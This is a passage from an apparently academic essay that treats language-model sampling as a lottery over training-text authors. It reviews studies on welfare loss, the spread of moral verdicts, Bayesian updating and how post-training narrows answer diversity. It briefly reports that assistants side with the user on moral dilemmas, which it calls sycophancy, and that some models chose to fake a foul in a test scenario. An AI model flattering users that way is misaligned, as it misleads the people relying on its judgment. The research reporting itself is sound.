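- In the Community Alignment data, 2,387 annotators compared language models' answers, which the analysis describes by 15 features.

They calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances loses compared with the system that maximises total welfare. Welfare here means the gain over tossing a coin.

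| Data set | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses correspond to ratios between about 1.2 and 1.7, far below the worst case, which has no upper limit. The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17. If every question had the same margin and everyone cared equally, the lottery would lose one minus the margin, or 34% for the kidney data. The actual loss is less than half as large, presumably because people agree most on the questions that matter most to them.

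Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the absence of the worst case to the kind of disagreement they found. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on which direction each feature should count but differ over how much. In the other two data sets, many people disagree about direction, but neither has the intense minority and weakly opposed majority that the worst case needs. This explanation is incomplete, because the food data show a larger loss than Community Alignment even though people mostly agree on direction. The majority margins track the losses better, and a sample of 19 people is small.

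The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The linear model correctly predicted 60.1% of choices it had not seen, and its average logarithmic penalty was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always guessing 50%. The estimated weights for individual people are therefore very noisy, and noise can make people seem to disagree more than they do. The kidney data are much more reliable. The linear model predicted 87.8% of unseen choices, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model could do much better than 93%. Adding squared terms raised the accuracy to 89.1%, and acting on the linear version would lose only 1.1% of welfare.

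When choices are precise, random dictatorship also spreads welfare more evenly than the other rules in all four data sets, with pooled ratings a distant second. Low variation isn't necessarily a merit, since coin tosses would give everyone exactly zero welfare. In Community Alignment, some annotators do worse than coin tosses under each of random dictatorship, pooled ratings and the welfare-maximising system. Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent this with a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. Raising the floor lowers average welfare, and a small number of people account for most of the loss.

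Every question in these data has two options, so the measured loss comes from the lottery sometimes following the smaller side. The data don't include shared second choices, as in the hospital case, or unequal ballots.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people, then simulated random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people who choose one model for everyone by average rating. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with lower average welfare. The study did not test a panel of one, which would be a random dictatorship, but the trend suggests it would do worse still.

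A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the US sample as a whole better than a representative panel of the same size, but it left non-white participants worse off. Whichever model a panel chose, many people preferred another. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

### Accepting a decision by lot

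People might reject a lottery even if it reduced their welfare only slightly. Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions*, writes that in his experience most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship for elections. He favours the rule himself. His impression isn't based on a survey, and it can't show how many people object or whether they would object as much to a lottery over hospital policies.

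He suggests two reasons for the dislike. The first is that voters distrust the draw, since an official could discard an unwelcome result and draw again. He proposes that each voter submit a secret six-digit number with their ranking. The sum seeds a random number generator that picks the ballot, so anyone with the votes can repeat the draw and check it. Nobody can steer the result as long as at least two voters keep their numbers secret.

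An operator could do something similar with a base model by publishing the random seed used for sampling. Anyone with a copy of the model could then, in principle, reproduce the answer, though they still couldn't check the ballots.

The second reason is that voters dislike giving minorities a chance of winning. Sewell finds this unreasonable because he thinks everyone should have a fair chance of representation. But he recommends his system for electing committees and parliaments, where several winners share the seats. He leaves aside how those bodies should make decisions. The hospital has to adopt a single policy. If it drew a ballot, it would have a 20% chance of adopting z, which 80 of the 100 authors rank last.

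## Experiments on whether models behave like a draw of one author

The welfare losses above apply to a language model only if its answers really come from a draw of one author. The hospital example turns that claim into four predictions that researchers can test:

- **Spread.** Over many separate conversations, a base model's answers divide in the authors' proportions: 45% for x, 35% for y and 20% for z.
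- **Persistence.** Within one conversation, the reasons and the answers to related questions come from the same outlook as the first verdict.
- **Updating.** As the text grows, the weights change by Bayes' rule.
- **Post-training.** An assistant's answers divide differently from those of the base model it came from.

### The spread of moral verdicts

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares models' moral verdicts with people's, using dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One user had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each reply gives a verdict and a reason. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise the forum, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 verdicts each.

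They then asked ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, at temperature 1. The gap on a dilemma is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the behaviour acceptable. The average gap ranged from 23 to 34 points across the models, and pooling answers from all ten gave an average gap of 22.

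The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. A model that always gave the majority verdict would therefore have an average gap of about 25 points, as would a model that gave each verdict half the time on every dilemma. The best models did only slightly better.

Models came close to people's split of verdicts only where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 30 points for the pooled answers and 34 for the GPT models. If 55% of people give one verdict and 45% the other, a gap of 34 points means the model gives one verdict at least 79% of the time. The gap was larger for every model at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 25 to 34 points, as expected, since greedy decoding keeps only the most likely verdict.

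The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories, such as autonomy, honesty and care. The ten most common categories made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's.

These results count against the idea that an assistant's verdicts follow a random dictatorship over the forum's users. They are weaker evidence about base models, because the study tested assistants. The forum's users are also English speakers who like to comment on strangers' quarrels, which makes them a different group from the people who wrote a base model's training text. A base model could reproduce the views of those people perfectly and still disagree with the forum.

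Wording also affected the answers. On the original posts, the divergence between the models and the commenters (zero is a perfect match) was 0.12 when over 90% of commenters backed the narrator and above 0.35 when over 90% condemned the narrator. After the neutral rewriting, it was 0.12 and 0.14. Russo and colleagues attribute the gap on the original posts to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to side with the user. People who read the original and rewritten versions agreed on the main facts at least 86% of the time, so the change in the answers came mostly from how the story was told.

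In an older survey, from May 2023, researchers tested wording more systematically. They put about 1,400 scenarios to 28 models, using three phrasings and presenting the two possible actions in both orders. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) summarises the results. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the common-sense action. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life, most models chose each action about half the time.

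A draw among divided authors would produce an even split, but so would other processes. A model that always picked whichever action came first would choose each action half the time across the two orders. Examining each order separately can reveal this bias, but the survey can't distinguish divided authors from a model that is guessing because it hasn't understood the question.

One survey result fits the earlier point that models learn what people write, not what they approve of. In a scenario where a basketball player could fake a foul, 11 of the 28 models chose to fake it. Shi and Scherrer suggest that stories of such minor cheating may be common in the training text.

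The earliest evidence about which moral outlooks a base model samples from comes from tests of GPT-3 in 2021, before OpenAI gave its models much post-training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) describes how GPT-3 summarised texts whose values differ from those most common in the United States. One was an Australian firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. A summary warned that the law would lead to confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to lobby against it.

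About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, much of it American. On the mixture reading, authors who write about guns in this way had enough weight to persist despite a prompt that contradicted them. The prompt may also have raised the weight of forum users, because one of the two templates was "TL;DR", which they often put before a summary. Johnson and colleagues ran each English text only six times and chose their examples as illustrations, so their study shows that such a voice can appear, but not how often it does.

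### Drawing a value profile for each answer

Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method that is close to a deliberate random dictatorship. They call it Dynamic Moral Profiling, and it has three steps:

1. They count how often people's reasons mention each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic, and blend these frequencies with the frequencies for all topics.
2. For each answer, a program draws a profile at random from the blended frequencies. A profile might give autonomy a weight of 0.5, care 0.3 and honesty 0.2.
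3. The prompt tells the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone.

The next answer gets a new profile, so many answers together contain many profiles, but one profile governs each answer.

The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. Where people were most divided, it fell from 31 points to 5. The models' reasons also became more varied, and the share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Replacing the 60 values with six broad categories from a psychological theory of morality did not improve the results, so the result depends on a detailed description of the voters.

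The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas calls for some caution. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points there, because 32 random answers rarely split exactly as the probabilities do. The smaller gap may mean that the draws were not fully independent or that the averaging let some errors cancel. A coin toss would also match people about as well on these dilemmas, since people are nearly evenly split. The average over all dilemmas is better evidence, because a coin toss would miss by about 25 points and profiling missed by 8.

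Some of the gain also comes from tuning a setting that controls how far the values for a topic can depart from the overall frequencies. Russo and colleagues tried five levels of this setting. The best gave the 8-point gap, and the others gave gaps between 12 and 18 points. On 300 new dilemmas, profiling reduced the gap from 24 points to 11, a smaller gain that is probably closer to what other users could expect.

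The profiles don't contain verdicts, so the method could have changed the model's reasons without changing its verdicts. The verdicts did change, which suggests that the values steered them. However, the profiles are invented. The program draws values according to how common they are, so a profile can combine values that no commenter holds together, and the model then generates the verdict such a person would reach. The method is therefore not a random dictatorship in the strict sense, unlike Wojtowicz and colleagues' design, which draws a real person and uses that person's preferences.

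In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fixed the electorate differently, by training six small models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. For each question, every small model writes a comment, and a larger model reads each comment separately and gives a set of answer probabilities for each. The system averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population, which is the mixture formula with known authors and chosen weights.

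On the scenarios that Shi and Scherrer describe, the method brought answers an average of 16.1% closer to the target than the best alternative did. The target for ambiguous scenarios was an even split, which the researchers chose by convention and did not measure in any population.

### Whether one outlook lasts

A test of whether a model behaves like one author has to compare its answers to related questions, because any split of answers to a single question fits some invented mix of outlooks. If two outlooks have weights of 60% and 40%, a model that draws a new author for each of two questions answers them from different outlooks in 48% of conversations, while a model that keeps one author never does. Both models give the same 60 to 40 split on each question, so a method that looks at one question at a time can't distinguish them. Russo and colleagues' method for measuring the gap has this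 limit, as does the 2023 survey.

Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia is still the clearest demonstration of persistence, but the network trained on it was small and each article had only one author.

A more recent experiment, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), tested real base models over a shorter stretch of text. The models wrote one side of an interview. An early turn described the participant as, for example, a Democrat, very conservative or a Protestant, and the interviewer then asked a question from a Pew survey about the economy. Another language model sorted the free-text replies into the survey's answer categories.

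Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the models' answers and in the real survey. For three base models, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75, so groups that differed more in the survey also tended to differ more in the simulation. The simulated differences were about 70% as large as the real ones. An outlook stated in one turn therefore carried over to the next answer, but in a weakened form. The experiment didn't test whether an outlook the model produced by itself would last, and it didn't follow one participant through a long series of questions.

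A model has more chances to drift from its author in a longer text. If the chance is 1% at each step, the chance that it drifts at least once in 100 steps is 63%. Falck, Wang and Holmes make this argument in their 2024 study of whether models update their predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

### Bayesian updating and the martingale test

Small networks can update almost exactly. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the correct Bayesian prediction. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one that gave a 1 on 20% of flips and one that gave a 1 on 80%, so the data were a mixture of two authors with equal weights.

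Feder and Urbanke compared this transformer with another trained on coins of every possible bias. On sequences from the two coins, the first transformer's total penalty over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the first transformer gained almost exactly the advantage that comes from knowing that only two authors exist. In another experiment, which mixed three complicated families of sequence, the larger transformers came within about 0.005 bits of the exact mixture prediction after four tokens.

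The transformers also behaved as if a sequence had a single source throughout. When Feder and Urbanke replaced the source partway through a test sequence, the exact Bayesian predictor, which assumes the source never changes, had an extra loss of 0.345 bits per token late in the sequence, and the transformer had an extra loss of 0.350. For a language model, the equivalent would be a text in which a second author takes over but the model keeps giving weight to evidence about the first.

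Hidden structure was harder to learn. In one test, each token stood for a pair of hidden symbols, and the mapping changed with every sequence. Two-layer transformers did no better than a method that ignored the pairs, but transformers with eight layers and four times as much training nearly matched the Bayesian predictor. Moral outlooks are also hidden, but nobody can write down the exact prediction for them, so this comparison is impossible for real text.

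*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether large models satisfy a weaker requirement called the martingale property. If a model has seen 50 coin tosses, its probability of heads on toss 51 should equal its probability of heads on toss 100, averaged over all the ways it might fill in the tosses between. The tosses it generates contain no new information about the coin, so they shouldn't change its forecast on average. The earlier calculation, in which an outlook's weight moved in every run but averaged 60, relies on the same principle.

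Researchers gave three kinds of data to six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The data were coin tosses, numbers scattered around a fixed average, and short statements about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The models then generated more data, and the researchers checked whether the averages drifted more than a Bayesian model's would.

- **Coin tosses.** After 50 real tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more. When they generated 100, more of them drifted.
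- **Numbers.** Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Patients.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not carry out Bayesian updating on such data.

The result has a narrower meaning for the random dictatorship reading, because the martingale test assumes that the order of the items carries no information. That is true of coin tosses but not always of what people write. Someone who makes up a list of coin tosses may avoid long runs of heads, so a model that was exactly a mixture of such authors would fail the test. The failures do show that the models don't treat a list as repeated draws from one fixed source. That would matter if the hospital asked a base model to write out the votes of 100 imaginary staff members in one document, because the later votes might come from a different electorate than the earlier ones. *Evaluating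 the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) relays the result in a discussion of models that stand in for people in social science.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian predictors, because they often change their predictions when someone reorders examples whose order shouldn't matter. But they argue that the useful question is how much these errors worsen the predictions. They gave two assistant versions of Qwen2.5 up to 256 random symbols and compared each model's prediction for the next symbol with the exact Bayesian prediction. The models' penalty for prediction error was higher by 0.011 to 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and by 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. The larger model did better in both cases.

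These figures make the models look slightly better than they are, because Chlon and colleagues first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each prediction. Small penalties also add up, so 0.02 bits at each of 50 steps totals 1 bit, which means the whole sequence gets half the probability it should have. Still, the two studies are compatible. Chlon and colleagues supplied the data and scored the next prediction, whereas Falck and colleagues let the models continue from their own output, where an early error can affect everything that follows. Sampling a long moral argument is like the setup Falck and colleagues used.

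Some researchers now treat Bayesian behaviour as an approximation and try to improve it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples, and filters out generated data that breaks the Bayesian pattern. None of these tests used moral questions.

### What post-training does to the lottery

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by giving the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it, then comparing the two distributions of answers. The usual measure is total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

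In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models which probabilities to follow, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and asked for one answer at a time, 200 times. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared simulated interviews with real survey answers. In both experiments, every assistant was further than its base model from the target, which was the stated probabilities in the first and the survey answers in the second.

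| Experiment | Model | Distance, base model | Distance, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Stated probabilities | Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Stated probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Survey on the economy | Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Survey on the economy | Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Survey on the economy | Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 |

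Jang and colleagues have good evidence that post-training itself causes the change. OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, had a distance from the stated probabilities of 0.236 as a base model and 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages of post-training. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. Jang and colleagues also added the post-training changes to a base model's parameters a fraction at a time, and the distance grew with the fraction. Mistral's assistant was not trained on human ratings, according to its developers' public description, but it showed the effect too, so ratings can't be the only cause.

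Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the exact probabilities for 15 pairs of models choosing among 30 numbers. Several base models gave each number a nearly equal chance, while one assistant put almost all its probability on a single number.

Raising the temperature does not restore the lottery. For some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the most likely answer was so much more probable than the others that recovering a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Even at temperature 1.5, Grief-Albert and colleagues' assistants repeated the same word pairs 8 to 14 times as much as the base models did.

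In a further test, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a survey question and a description of a person that listed only race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and repeated the call 50 times. For 57% of the combinations of description and question, it gave the same answer every time. Many people who share those six traits disagree with one another, so 50 draws from among them should usually include different answers. Identical answers would not be a fault if each description identified one fixed voter in a random dictatorship.

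The evidence on moral questions is older and less precise. In the 2023 survey, a few large proprietary models, unlike most, consistently chose the same side in ambiguous scenarios, whatever the wording. These models tended to agree with one another, and most had been trained extensively on human preferences. Feng and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on the same scenarios. The post-trained models were rightly confident in the clear cases, but they were also confident in the ambiguous ones. The base models matched the even split in ambiguous cases but were also unsure in clear ones.

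That last result is a reason not to read a base model's wide spread as a faithful lottery, because a spread that doesn't narrow when nearly everyone agrees is partly noise. The survey on the economy is another reason for caution. An even division among the four answers would have a distance of 0.271 from the real responses, about the same as the base models in the table. But the base models beat the even division in 20 of 21 comparisons on a measure that also counts how far a wrong answer is from the right one on the survey's scale. Together with the differences between groups, this suggests that the base models' spread contains real information about people, mixed with a good deal of randomness.

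Santurkar and colleagues (2023), cited by Grief-Albert and colleagues, also found that base models were closer to survey respondents than assistants were. Drawing on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training makes the model answer as one character, the Assistant, so when asked to speak as a Democrat it gives the Assistant's impression of a Democrat. This would explain why the assistants exaggerated the differences between groups, making them about twice as large as in the survey. But post-training might instead make every answer more predictable without involving any character, and Grief-Albert and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

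Assistants still contain information about the spread of opinion that their samples don't show. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, its estimates were at a distance of 0.22 from the Pew results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people. An assistant that always recommended x to the hospital might therefore still estimate fairly accurately how many authors favour each policy. An operator who wanted the lottery could ask for these percentages and draw a verdict with an ordinary random number generator. This would be a lottery over verdicts, and the model would write reasons afterwards to fit the verdict drawn.

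Developers can also fix the sampling itself. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary post-training moved models further from the target distributions on every task it tested, and proposed a post-training method meant to preserve variety. In 21 comparisons with base models, the method came closer to the target in 10, matched the base model in 10 and did worse in one.

The largest model in the table has 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far these results extend to the most capable systems. Outside researchers can't make the same comparison on those systems because their developers don't release the base models.
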